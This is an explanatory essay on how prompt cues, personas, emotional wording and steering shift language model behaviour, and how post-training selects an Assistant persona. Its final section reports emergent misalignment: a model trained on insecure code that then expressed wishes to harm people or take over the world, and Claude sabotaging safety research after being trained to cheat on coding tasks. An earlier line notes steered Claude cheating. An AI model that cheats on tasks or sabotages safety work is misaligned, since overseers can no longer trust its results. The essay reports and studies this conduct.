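The researchers had 1,000 statements for each persona, including one that "believes life has no meaning", and asked the model whether each statement was something it would say. The persona would answer yes to half of the statements and no to the rest, so a model that had merely learned to say yes would be right only half the time. Before the test question, the prompt contained up to 128 other questions, each with the answer the persona would give. The researchers then recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and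 "No".

They also steered the model at strengths from −10 to 10, using a difference between two average activations, like Karvonen's skill vector. Their formula for the log odds of the persona is

log odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

The constant b is the prior log odds, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant a sets how much steering counts, and γ sets how much the examples count. The exponent makes later examples count for less. In earlier experiments, each further example improved a model's predictions by a shrinking amount, roughly A/n^α for the nth, and these amounts add up to a multiple of N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues took this discounting method from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). The square root in the worked example corresponds to α = 0.5.

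In the formula, steering adds the same amount of log odds whatever the prompt contains. For this reason the researchers describe steering as changing the prior, and examples as supplying evidence. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

N* = [−(a × m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In the square-root version of the worked example, steering that adds 1.2 to the log odds would lower this number from about 15 to 8. More generally, steering towards a persona should shift the whole S-shaped curve to the left, and steering away should shift it to the right.

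The model behaved in this way. The researchers fitted the four constants for each persona at some steering strengths, then used them to predict the model's answers at the others. The predicted probabilities correlated with the actual ones at an average of 0.98 across five personas. The correlations were 0.98 and 0.97 for two other open models of similar size, from Alibaba's Qwen series and Google's Gemma series. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

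The correlation of 0.98 is limited evidence for the formula, because the probabilities mostly rise smoothly from near 0 to near 1 and any S-shaped curve with adjustable constants would match them fairly well. The test also held out steering strengths rather than whole personas, so it doesn't show that the constants for one persona predict another. The predicted turning points are better evidence, because they are accurate only if the formula gets the combined effect of steering and examples right. Their correlation with the observed turning points was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

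The rule for steering also holds only within a limited range. At high steering strengths, the answers drifted towards 50-50, even after many examples. If steering only raised the prior, they should have made the persona nearly certain. The researchers think that adding too much of the vector moves the activations outside the region where they represent the concept linearly. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

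### Kinds of cue

Examples are convenient for experiments because researchers can count them. Ordinary prompts mix examples with other cues, some of which distinguish between voices more strongly than others.

Genre and layout are often the strongest cues in a prompt, since some layouts appear almost exclusively in one kind of document. Reynolds and McDonell tested this by having two versions of GPT-3 translate French sentences into English. One prompt was just "French:" and the sentence, with "English:" on the next line. The scores below measure overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

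| Prompt | Smaller GPT-3 | Larger GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Colon layout, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Colon layout, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Colon layout, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Sentence about a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

In the larger model, a prompt with just two labels and their colons produced better translations than ten worked examples in OpenAI's format. In many of the failures with OpenAI's prompt, the model carried on in French or produced blanks for someone else to fill in, as in a school exercise, rather than translating badly. These are reasonable continuations of a text that begins with an instruction and a French sentence. The colon layout makes them much less likely, as would putting quotation marks around the sentence. Reynolds and McDonell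 think a good prompt has to be inconsistent with the continuations its writer doesn't want. In log-odds terms, the prompt should be improbable under the voices that would produce those continuations.

A prompt can also supply the opening words of the answer, which work in a similar way. A diary entry that continues with "I let it ring" sounds resigned, and a cheerful next sentence would need some explanation. Reynolds and McDonell started GPT-3's answers with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." The model then worked through f(f(3)), for f(x) = x², in the orderly manner of a textbook and got 27. The correct answer is 81, so the opening words had selected a way of writing without making the model better at arithmetic.

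People often give a model cues by accident through register and spelling. A prompt in lower case with "2day" for "today" is evidence of an informal document, and a base model should tend to continue informally. Karvonen's chess model may likewise have treated random opening moves as a sign of weak players. A misspelling can affect more than the spelling of the continuation, because the model has learned from billions of documents in which misspellings occur alongside other features of the text.

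Naming a speaker in a prompt can replace a long description. Reynolds and McDonell suggest putting a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, because each name brings opinions, manner and background assumptions that would take paragraphs to list. A familiar situation can do the same. They say that a prompt asking the model to be thorough and to point out the user's mistakes might lead to a comic dialogue in which the model's character finds fault with everything and grows more and more exasperated. A scene between a teacher and a student implies the same qualities and is more likely to keep them stable. A name helps only if the training texts associate it with a way of writing. An obscure name adds little, and a famous one may also add little if people mostly know it for something else.

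An instruction names the behaviour directly, as in "translate" or "rephrase this so that a child can understand it". It is short, but it depends on the model having already learned what the words refer to. A base model may also follow an instruction with another instruction, whereas a post-trained model will usually carry it out.

Examples suit behaviour that is hard to name, such as a private format or one person's sense of humour, but they are easy to misread. In the translation test, one example with the colon layout gave worse results than none. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 often treated the example as the start of a story and carried some of its content into the translation. The score recovered with ten examples, because their unrelated subjects made a story unlikely.

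### Telling and showing

A writer who wants a sad answer from a model can ask for sadness or include examples of sad answers in the prompt. In *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) compared both methods in gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model from 2023. They used 40 factual questions and 40 that invited an opinion, and asked for an answer to each question in each of six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. In one prompt, they asked the model to name the capital of France while expressing disgust.

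A separate classifier labelled the emotion in each of the 480 answers. The researchers combined its labels into an F1 score, which is 1 if every answer shows the intended emotion. When the prompt didn't request an emotion, the classifier rated 55 of the model's 80 answers neutral and 23 joyful.

| Prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.738 |
| Instruction plus a persona called Paul | 0.739 |
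| Instruction to explain the emotion step by step | 0.533 |
| Six human-written examples, one per emotion | 0.785 |
| Six human-written examples by a different author | 0.645 |
| Six examples written by another language model | 0.605 |
| Six examples from a dataset of emotional conversations | 0.533 |

The best plain instruction scored 0.738. Adding good examples to it raised the score to 0.785, while adding examples from the conversation dataset lowered it by 0.2. The best step-by-step prompt scored 0.533, partly because the model often gave one-word answers to factual questions and then justified them as emotional, sometimes attributing the same word to several emotions. The gap between that prompt and the best examples is therefore not a fair comparison of showing with telling.

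The scores of two sets of human-written examples differed by 0.14, three times the best set's gain over the instruction. The sets had different authors, answered different questions and listed the emotions in a different order, though using the better set's order did not help much. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the best of many prompts and to report its score, which probably inflates that score a little. The study supports using examples over an instruction only when the examples are well chosen, and only for this one model.

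The log-odds account may explain why the effects of examples vary so much. An example gives the model evidence about all of its features, while an instruction to be sad gives evidence about little besides sadness. Some of the language-model examples contained emojis and hashtags, and the answers took on a similar online style. If the examples are short or come from a conversation about something else, the model may copy those features as readily as the emotion. Sahler and Jentzsch recommend choosing examples that match the desired output in linguistic style as well as tone.

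In this test, personas added almost nothing to the plain instruction, whether they were female, male, or one of two well-known emotion researchers, Paul Ekman and Lisa Feldman Barrett. That is less surprising than it seems, because people who study disgust don't usually express it in their writing. In Andreas's example, attributing answers to a careful professor did improve their accuracy, and professors do tend to write carefully.

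When asked to show sadness while giving the formula of table salt, the model replied that it was feeling a bit sad because it didn't know the formula. It answered correctly when it wasn't asked for an emotion. The people who might write a sad answer to a chemistry question plausibly include those who don't know the answer, and the prompt didn't exclude them.

### Where the rule fits poorly

Bigelow and colleagues compared two hypotheses, that the persona is present and that it is absent. A real prompt selects among many voices, and evidence against one can leave several others plausible. Capitals in the text about the landlord make the diary unlikely, but they suit the comic monologue almost as well as the forum post. One of the researchers' tasks had three possible answers, and the model had to learn that the labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences had changed places. Their formula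 predicted the results with a correlation of 0.96, but it still compared only two rules for using the labels.

Yes-or-no questions also make a persona unusually easy to detect, because the formula treats the probability of the matching answer as the probability of the persona, and that answer is a single token. In a diary or a complaint, a voice shows in choices spread over hundreds of words, and the model's earlier text becomes further evidence for whichever voice it started in. Nobody has shown that the same four constants would describe how a mood develops in free writing.

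Most of these models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The formula worked as well in a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, with a correlation of 0.98, but that model took on the personas after only a few examples. Larger models may extract more evidence from each example. If so, the curve might have the same shape in current systems, but with different numbers.

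A more basic objection is that models may not follow Bayes' rule. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested whether models' beliefs stay coherent as evidence accumulates, and whether they match the posterior that the rule prescribes. The models generally violated the rule. This conflicts less with the persona results than it seems to. An ideal reasoner who treated the examples as independent would count them equally, and Bigelow and colleagues needed the exponent α because models don't count them that way. Their formula also fits averages over 100 random sets of examples better than it fits individual answers. It describes how cues combine on average, and a model can fit that description without reasoning correctly about any particular body of evidence.

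The rule also takes the strength of each cue as given. We can use it to add 1.2 and 0.7, but not to work out why one sentence has a strength of 1.2 or whether rewording it would change that. Both questions matter a great deal to anyone who wants to reuse a prompt.

### Personas that don't transfer

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents write prompts such as "You accept moderate risk" or "You grew up and live in India." In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such statements, using 57 attributes and open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked a model the same question under two personas that differed in one attribute, and recorded the change in the log odds of answer A over answer B.

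The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of each model to calculate how many times larger each attribute's effect was after post-training. They then tested whether these multipliers predicted the effects on 45 new questions. In six of seven models, separate multipliers predicted at least slightly better than a single multiplier for all attributes, but the advantage was statistically secure in only two. In OLMo-3, the clearest case, separate multipliers removed only 8% of the squared error that the single multiplier left.

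They then tested whether the pattern holds when the prompt is reworded. The original prompts addressed the model as "you", while the reworded ones described a respondent in the third person and asked for that person's selection. The table compares multipliers carried over from the original prompts, with one overall adjustment for strength, with multipliers learned from the reworded prompts. Each point is 1% of the total squared size of the effects.

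| Model | Loss from keeping the old pattern after rewording | Loss after changing only the examples |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Tülu | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The loss from rewording was statistically significant in all six models, while the loss from changing the examples was significant only in OLMo-3. The comparison already allowed for the persona becoming stronger or weaker overall, so the loss shows that rewording changed how much some attributes counted relative to others. In OLMo-3, Tülu and Llama-3.1, the old pattern predicted the new effects worse than applying the same multiplier to every attribute did. In all six models, a version of the test that used only the post-trained models also favoured relearning the pattern after rewording.

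Zhou and colleagues describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable" but don't identify a mechanism. On the log-odds account, the wording may itself be a cue about genre. "You accept moderate risk" could open a role-playing game or a personality quiz, and "Profile of the respondent" suggests a survey record. The same trait may affect people's answers differently in these kinds of document, so its weight would depend on which kind the model infers from the prompt. If so, the amount a persona statement adds to the log odds depends partly on the other cues in the prompt.

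The problem is also easy to overlook, because two prompts can look almost interchangeable when both make the model respond strongly to personas, even if different personas matter most under each prompt. The multipliers from the old and new prompts had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 before the researchers subtracted the average that all the attributes share, and 0.15 to 0.63 afterward.

Setting the persona in a different country did less damage, and the patterns for 16 psychological attributes, values and emotional traits remained useful. Moving between models was harder. One model's measured persona effects, rescaled to suit a second model, typically accounted for about 47% of the squared size of the second model's effects on new questions. Effects from the second model's own base version, scaled up, accounted for 62% to 79%. A persona prompt tuned carefully on one model may therefore need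 testing again on another.

Surrounding a trait with other information weakened its effect the most. In base models, a trait in a full profile of a person had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. We would expect some weakening if each new piece of evidence adds less than the last. Under the square-root rule, the 25th example adds about a tenth as much as the first, but an example would add as little as 2% only after more than 600 others. The rest of the profile may also have already determined the answer, or the trait may be hard to pick out of a long text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the effects were so small that rounding in the computer's arithmetic could have affected them.

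A persona can also work reliably and still misrepresent the people it describes. Zhou and colleagues compared the models' answers with American survey data. In 57% to 70% of comparisons, the models' answers correctly showed which of two groups was more likely to give a particular answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. The voice a prompt selects for a devout rural voter may owe more to what other people have written about such voters than to anything they wrote themselves.

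## What the mood of a prompt does to the answer

Most people who write to a chat model don't give it a persona, but their messages show when they are annoyed, worried or in a hurry. If a prompt is evidence about the kind of text it belongs to, this mood should affect the reply. Suppose the tenant without heating asks a chat model, in capitals, whether she can withhold her rent. The model might reply in a tense way (an effect on tone), suggest going to court when it would have suggested a letter in reply to a calmer message (an effect on content), or get the law wrong (an effect on accuracy). Advice about prompting often treats evidence for one of these effects as evidence for the others.

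### When the model continues the writer's own text

The early studies used small base models. Patel and Pavlick (2021), in *Was it “said” or was it “claimed”?*, prompted GPT-2 with 11,735 pairs of opening sentences that differed by a few words. The pairs came from Wikipedia, where editors had rewritten slanted sentences to make them neutral. In one pair, Bush either "claimed" or "said" that a law had led to charges against more than 400 suspects. The models continued each sentence three times, for up to 300 tokens.

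The models used more positive and more negative words after slanted openings than after neutral ones. Positive words made up 5.0% of the text after a slanted opening and 4.0% after a neutral one. For negative words, the figures were 4.9% and 3.8%. The two sets of openings hardly differed in sentiment, so the models weren't just continuing an existing mood. A word like "claimed" suggests that the writer has an opinion, and opinionated writers use stronger words, whether they approve or disapprove.

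The effect on content was much weaker. When Patel and Pavlick sorted the continuations into ten broad topics, they found no significant difference between the two sets. Some names, such as Trump and Israel, were more prominent after slanted openings, but the researchers describe this as anecdotal and saw no obvious such trend in GPT-3.

*Manipulating the Perceived Personality Traits of Language Models* (Caron and Srivastava, 2023) studied personality in the same way. The researchers gave a Big Five questionnaire to GPT-2 and to BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The models had to complete statements such as "I am ___ the life of the party" with a word from "never" to "always". Before each question, the researchers added one completed statement and varied its strength.

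For a typical statement, the scores followed its strength closely, with a median correlation of 0.84 for BERT and 0.81 for GPT-2. The means were only 0.40 and 0.54, because some statements moved the scores the wrong way. The researchers suspect double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself." When the same statement came up as a question, a model could also score well by copying the word it had just seen. Correcting for this lowered the means to 0.25 and 0.40.

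The effect carried over to free text. After "I am always interested in people. When I have work to do, I", GPT-2 continued with "often get curious about people." Caron and Srivastava then used such passages as the context for a new questionnaire. The resulting scores correlated at 0.49 with the scores from the original statements, so the passages kept a good part of the personality, at least by GPT-2's own scoring.

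In both studies, the prompt and the continuation have the same implied writer. We would expect the mood to carry over, because people rarely change their tone halfway through a paragraph. In a chat, the reply has a different speaker from the prompt, and that speaker's mood needn't match the user's.

### When the model replies

Zhang and Zhong measured how often a reply shows the same emotion as the message it answers. They gave two small chat models emotional remarks from their Reddit-style collection. The system prompt was either empty, "You are very emotional." or "You always remain calm and composed." A larger model then labelled the emotion in each reply.

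The first four columns of figures give the percentage of remarks in each emotion that received a reply in the same emotion. The last column gives the percentage of sad replies that answered a sad remark.

| Model and system prompt | Anger | Joy | Neutral | Sadness | Sad replies that answered sad remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 18 | 81 | 83 | 56 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B, emotional | 9 | 76 | 21 | 95 | 15 |
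| Qwen3-4B, calm | 6 | 73 | 84 | 51 | 43 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, none | 16 | 58 | 88 | 49 | 50 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, emotional | 20 | 56 | 33 | 82 | 15 |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B, calm | 14 | 60 | 83 | 51 | 44 |

Without a system prompt, the models often answered joyful remarks joyfully but seldom answered angry ones angrily. A system prompt asking for calm changed little, presumably because the models were already calm. Asking for emotion changed the answers a lot, mostly by making them sad. Qwen3-4B then answered almost every sad remark sadly, but it did the same to many remarks that weren't sad, and it answered angry remarks angrily less often than before.

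The user's mood affects the tone of a reply, but often indirectly, because the model answers as a sympathetic listener would. The system prompt affects the tone more directly, since it describes the speaker who will reply. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models labelled both the remarks and the replies, and at least one label seems wrong. A remark labelled as sad reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!"

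Larger models also follow instructions about mood. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers had GPT-4 chat with people while imitating either an anxious or a non-anxious state. The anxious version sent more negative messages (a difference of 1.58 standard deviations) and far fewer positive ones (2.93 standard deviations). The sentiment of the model's messages was associated with the sentiment of participants' replies, so moods may also spread from model to user.

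### Giving a model an anxiety questionnaire

Some researchers have tried to put a model into a mood and then measure that mood with a psychiatric questionnaire. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) started by giving twelve models a 21-item anxiety questionnaire. One item is "I feel agonized over my problems", with answers ranging from "almost never" to "almost always". The researchers kept only the six models that responded consistently enough when the answers were reordered and the items reworded.

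They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts of about 100 words on something that made them anxious, and neutral texts on a fact they knew, such as the origin of the chocolate chip cookie. With an anxious text before each item, all six models scored higher than with a neutral text, and four also scored higher than with no text. The exceptions were GPT-3 and Falcon-40b-instruct, which already averaged more than 3 on the four-point scale. They were also the only two of the six not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

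In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) tested whether a soothing text could undo the effect of a distressing one. They gave GPT-4 a questionnaire about current anxiety, with statements such as "I am tense" and total scores from 20 to 80. Before each statement, they placed a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long. In some runs, they followed the account with a mindfulness exercise of similar length.

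| Text before each statement | Average score | Range across texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | – |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | 61.6 (road accident) to 77.2 (military) |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | 35.6 (exercise written for chatbots) to 54.0 (winter scene) |

For people, scores up to 37 count as low anxiety and scores of 45 or more count as high. Neutral texts raised the score less than any traumatic story and lowered it less than any relaxation exercise, so the content of the texts affected the score, not just the extra length.

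The scores changed a lot, but they measure only the mood GPT-4 displayed. Each statement came straight after someone's account of a car crash or an attack. If GPT-4 continued as the person in the story, it would agree that it was tense, just as a novelist would when filling in the form for a character. The relaxation exercise gives the character a reason to have calmed down. The scores would look much the same whether or not the network was in a state resembling anxiety when it produced them.

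The questionnaire used by Coda-Forno and colleagues covers somatic anxiety, the kind people feel in their bodies. A language model has no body, yet it gives consistent answers. Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "state anxiety" metaphorically, for what GPT-4 reports about itself.

A low score wouldn't rule out a represented emotion either, since when researchers steered Claude towards desperation, it cheated without sounding desperate. To learn whether a traumatic story changes a represented mood, researchers would have to read the model's activations while it answered, then check whether the same state was present during an unrelated task.

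### Did the anxiety change other answers?

Coda-Forno and colleagues did look at an unrelated task. They gave the models short scenes and asked a question about each. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab on Uber, and the question is "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" The scene doesn't say, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The researchers counted naming either person as biased.

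Anxious texts increased the number of biased answers, but so did neutral ones, such as a text about cookies. In a statistical model that also accounted for the questionnaire scores, each kind of text roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text, and the researchers could not distinguish the two effects.

There was also a smaller relationship, in which texts that led to higher anxiety scores tended to lead to more biased answers. This is the basis for the paper's claim that stronger anxiety increases bias. But the relationship also held among the neutral texts, such as those about trees or cookies, where the questionnaire score may not be measuring anxiety. It was absent in GPT-4 and Claude-1. OpenAI had accidentally included the test in GPT-4's training data, and the researchers suspect something similar for Claude-1.

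Unrelated text before a question can make the answer worse. When a user describes a frightening day before asking for advice, the description adds both a mood and a hundred extra words. To separate the effects of the two, researchers need to compare it with a neutral text of similar length.

### Emotional prefixes and benchmark scores

A prompt's mood can affect an answer's tone or content without affecting its accuracy, which is the easiest of the three to measure. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put one short emotional sentence, in most cases written by GPT-4o, before each of a set of questions with known answers. For example, "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!" might come before a multiple-choice question about saving for a holiday.

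They covered six emotions and six benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The averages are over all six emotions.

| Model | No emotion | Emotional prefix, average | Angry prefix | Paraphrased version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 95.0 | 94.8 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
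| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 90.5 |

Angry prefixes lowered GPT-OSS's score by 1.8 points, the largest drop from any prefix. In the other three models, no emotion changed the score by as much as half a point. Putting the emotional sentence in the middle or at the end made little difference. Paraphrasing the question lowered scores more than any emotion did, perhaps because a paraphrase can obscure a detail that the calculation needs.

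Accuracy on medical exam questions was similarly stable. Strengthening the wording from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" produced only small changes in no consistent direction. The largest effects were on SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Emotion is part of that test's subject matter, so an emotional prompt may change how a model interprets the situation. Zhao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which emotional descriptions led models to punish unfairness more harshly, which changes the content of the answer but isn't necessarily an error.

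GPT-4o's sentences may exaggerate how an angry user writes, so the researchers had four graduate students write emotional sentences for 250 medical questions, of which 219 could be scored. Qwen3-14B did about equally well with the students' sentences and GPT-4o's, and which set did slightly better depended on the emotion. The students' sentences were often milder. For one question, GPT-4o's angry sentence was "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" and the student's was "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice." With only 219 questions, each answer changes the score by almost half a percentage point, so the comparison could easily miss a small effect.

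#### Can a well-chosen emotion help?

An average close to zero could conceal gains on some questions and losses on others. Zhao and colleagues tried to exploit this with a small network, EmotionRL, that reads a question and picks one of the six emotions. They trained it on a record of which emotional versions of each training question the model had answered correctly. If rᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is 1 when emotion k led to the right answer on question i and 0 otherwise, the training target for that emotion is

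wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = exp(rᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ − r̄ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − r̄ᵢ)

where r̄ᵢ is the average over the six emotions. An emotion that led to a right answer gets e, or about 2.7, times the weight of one that didn't. A question that the model gets right under every emotion gives them all equal weight, so it teaches the network nothing about which to choose.

On five benchmarks, choosing an emotion for each question did at least as well as the average result from using one emotion throughout, and often better. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the emotional signal is useful. But any six different sentences would change some of a model's answers, and a network could learn to choose among those too. The network could also beat the average by learning which emotion works best overall. The experiment needs a comparison with six unemotional sentences of the same length to show that the emotions caused the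 improvement.

### Appeals, tips and missing code

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional language generally improves answers. Zhang and Zhong cite EmotionPrompt, a 2023 method that adds emotional stimuli to prompts, as showing that such stimuli can improve performance. The interventions differ somewhat, since an appeal can state that the answer matters, while Zhao and colleagues' sentences only express a feeling. A request to be careful might help for reasons that have little to do with its mood. Still, if emotion alone improved answers, the effect should have shown up across six benchmarks.

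Users also tried combining several appeals. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports a 2023 test of this in Aider, a tool that has language models edit code. The prompt said that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by incomplete code. The test used 89 tasks that tended to make GPT-4 Turbo write comments in place of code. Adding the appeals lowered the scores. Changing the format in which the model had to write its edits raised the score from 20% to 61% and reduced the number of tasks with such comments from 12 to 4.

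The tip and the disability were in the same prompt, so we can't separate their effects. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) has a better design, with separate offers of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 and a version that refuses to tip. Performance should vary with the amount if models respond to the generosity of an offer. If any remark about money has the same effect, the likely cause is the extra sentence.

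### The mood of the passage

A prompt often includes a document, which can have a mood of its own. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, collected passages from old books in eight emotional tones, including sarcasm, plus neutral passages, and asked Llama-3.1-8B factual questions about them. The model answered 48% of questions correctly for neutral passages and 31% for angry ones, with the other tones between 34% and 39%. Training on the dataset raised the neutral score to 58% and the angry score to 42%, but the gap remained.

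These gaps are far larger than those from emotional prefixes, but each tone had different passages and questions, so something other than tone could explain them. Neutral passages averaged 177 words, while passages in each of the other tones averaged between 44 and 77. The researchers also kept only questions that a larger model answered correctly and a smaller one got wrong, which may have made the questions harder for some tones than for others.

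Human readers who answered a sample of the final questions gave the expected answer to 47% of those about neutral passages and 37% of those about angry ones, so part of the model's gap probably comes from the questions themselves. The questions don't explain all of it, because people did slightly better on frightening passages than on neutral ones, while the model did much worse.

Reichman and colleagues also found that a classifier could identify a passage's tone with 86% accuracy from how the model distributed its attention over the words. This shows that the model processes passages with different tones differently, but the classifier could also have used their different lengths. A cleaner test would be to rewrite the same passage in several tones, keeping its facts and length fixed, and ask the model the same question about each version. The researchers used rewritten passages in training,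 but the gap between 48% and 31% comes from the original passages.

### Did ChatGPT get lazy in December?

In late 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT was refusing tasks or leaving them half finished. Some suggested that it had learned from its training texts that people work less in December. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said the change "certainly isn't intentional" and promised to look into it.

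The winter explanation is somewhat plausible, because a chat system's prompt often includes the date, which can affect the answer like any other cue. If people wrote shorter or lazier answers in December, and the network had learned this, a December date could make such answers more likely.

A developer, Rob Lynch, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task 954 times. The system prompt said it was May in half of the runs and December in the other half. The answers averaged 4,298 in length in May and 4,086 in December, a difference of about 5%. A t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, put the odds of so large a gap arising by chance at less than one in four million.

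The result did not hold up. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test assumes normally distributed data and the lengths were not normally distributed. Using a test suited to non-normal data, Arawjo found no significant difference. That finding counts for more than the objection, which is not very strong because the average of 477 lengths is usually close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not.

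Even a reliable difference of 5% would not have explained the complaints, because shorter code isn't necessarily incomplete and Lynch used only one task. There was also evidence of laziness after the holidays. In January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to be less lazy, but Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* found that it did worse than the previous version on the same kind of coding tasks. In February, OpenAI's chief executive said that ChatGPT should now be "much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Differences between versions of the model are a more likely cause than the time of year, although Aider's tests weren't designed to compare these explanations.

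### Are models copying how people respond?

The December rumour is a special case of a common explanation for how a prompt's mood affects the answer. On a forum, a rude question may get a curt answer and a desperate one a careful answer. A model trained on those exchanges would learn the pattern and give users the kind of answer that people in their mood usually get.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about base models, since the training loss rewards such behavior. The GPT-2 studies' findings on tone fit it. It explains chat models less well. Zhang and Zhong's models seldom responded angrily to angry users, although such replies can't be rare on Reddit. Post-training had presumably taught the models to reply like a patient assistant rather than a typical forum user. If rude questions led to careless answers, the angry prefixes should have hurt accuracy more consistently than they did.

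The explanation is also too easy to fit to any result. If desperate prompts got better answers, we could say that people try harder to help someone in need. If they got worse answers, we could say that desperate people tend to post where nobody knows the answer. Until someone measures how people respond to desperate posts, we can't use the explanation to predict which result to expect.

Researchers could use an open model whose training texts are public. They could collect questions on the same subject from those texts, sort them by tone, and compare the length, tone and accuracy of the replies. They could then use these measurements to predict how the base model should respond to each tone, including when it shouldn't respond at all. Comparing the base model with its post-trained version would show how much of the pattern remains after post-training.

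The strongest test would be to change how the training text responds to rudeness. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same questions and answers, pairing the rude questions with careful answers for one copy and careless answers for the other. If models copy how people respond, rudeness should improve the first copy's answers and worsen the second's. If rudeness had the same effect on both, the cause would have to be something else, such as a few extra words distracting the model.

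## What assistant training keeps, suppresses and adds

Chat models are patient with angry users, presumably because of post-training. Post-training could give the network a patient character it couldn't produce before, or it could make the network more likely to produce one it could already write. Marks and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which they call the persona selection model.

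### The persona selection model

The theory makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches a network a distribution over personas. This includes hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative.
2. Post-training updates the distribution, with each training example as evidence. If an example pairs an input x with an answer y, the hypotheses that predicted y gain probability and those that predicted something else lose it.
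3. The result is still a distribution over Assistant personas, so chance and the text of a conversation continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears.
4. The Assistant's behaviour is a key determinant of what the whole system does. To predict the system, we should ask what the Assistant would do, according to what the network has learned about it.

The second claim is Bayes' rule applied to a training example instead of a prompt:

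P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". An answer that a persona would be likely to give raises the probability of that persona and of everything else the network associates with it.

The theory is compatible with post-training teaching new abilities. No character in the pretraining texts knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network has to learn both the format and that the Assistant knows it. The theory is also compatible with the network sometimes ceasing to play the Assistant. When a user's whole message was the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of Python, apparently because the message looked like a blank in a program's template.

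### What an example says about a character

A hypothetical example shows how training on one narrow task could change the Assistant's whole character. Suppose that before some extra training, the Assistant is careful with probability 97%, careless with probability 2% and malicious with probability 1%. In each training example, a user asks for ordinary code and gets code with a hidden security flaw. The careful character would write such code 1% of the time, the careless one 10% and the malicious one 40%.

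| Character | Before | After one example | After two | After two, if the user asked for the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 62% | 5% | 97% |
| Careless | 2% | 13% | 11% | 2% |
| Malicious | 1% | 25% | 84% | 1% |

In the last column, the user wants the flaw, perhaps for a lesson on security. All three characters are equally likely to comply, so the answer provides no evidence about which of them is writing.

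Marks and colleagues describe a similar pattern that Betley and colleagues found in 2025. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When the prompts in the same training examples explicitly request insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues also report that when Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, Claude sabotaged safety research as well, and that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented the broader misalignment.

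The theory could have predicted little beyond the direction of this effect, because its size depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. An unexplained flaw in a simple program suggests malice more than good code does, so training on such flaws should make malice more likely than it was before. But most people who write insecure code are careless or in a hurry. If the trained model had stayed friendly, someone could have said that it had inferred an incompetent but well-meaning programmer.

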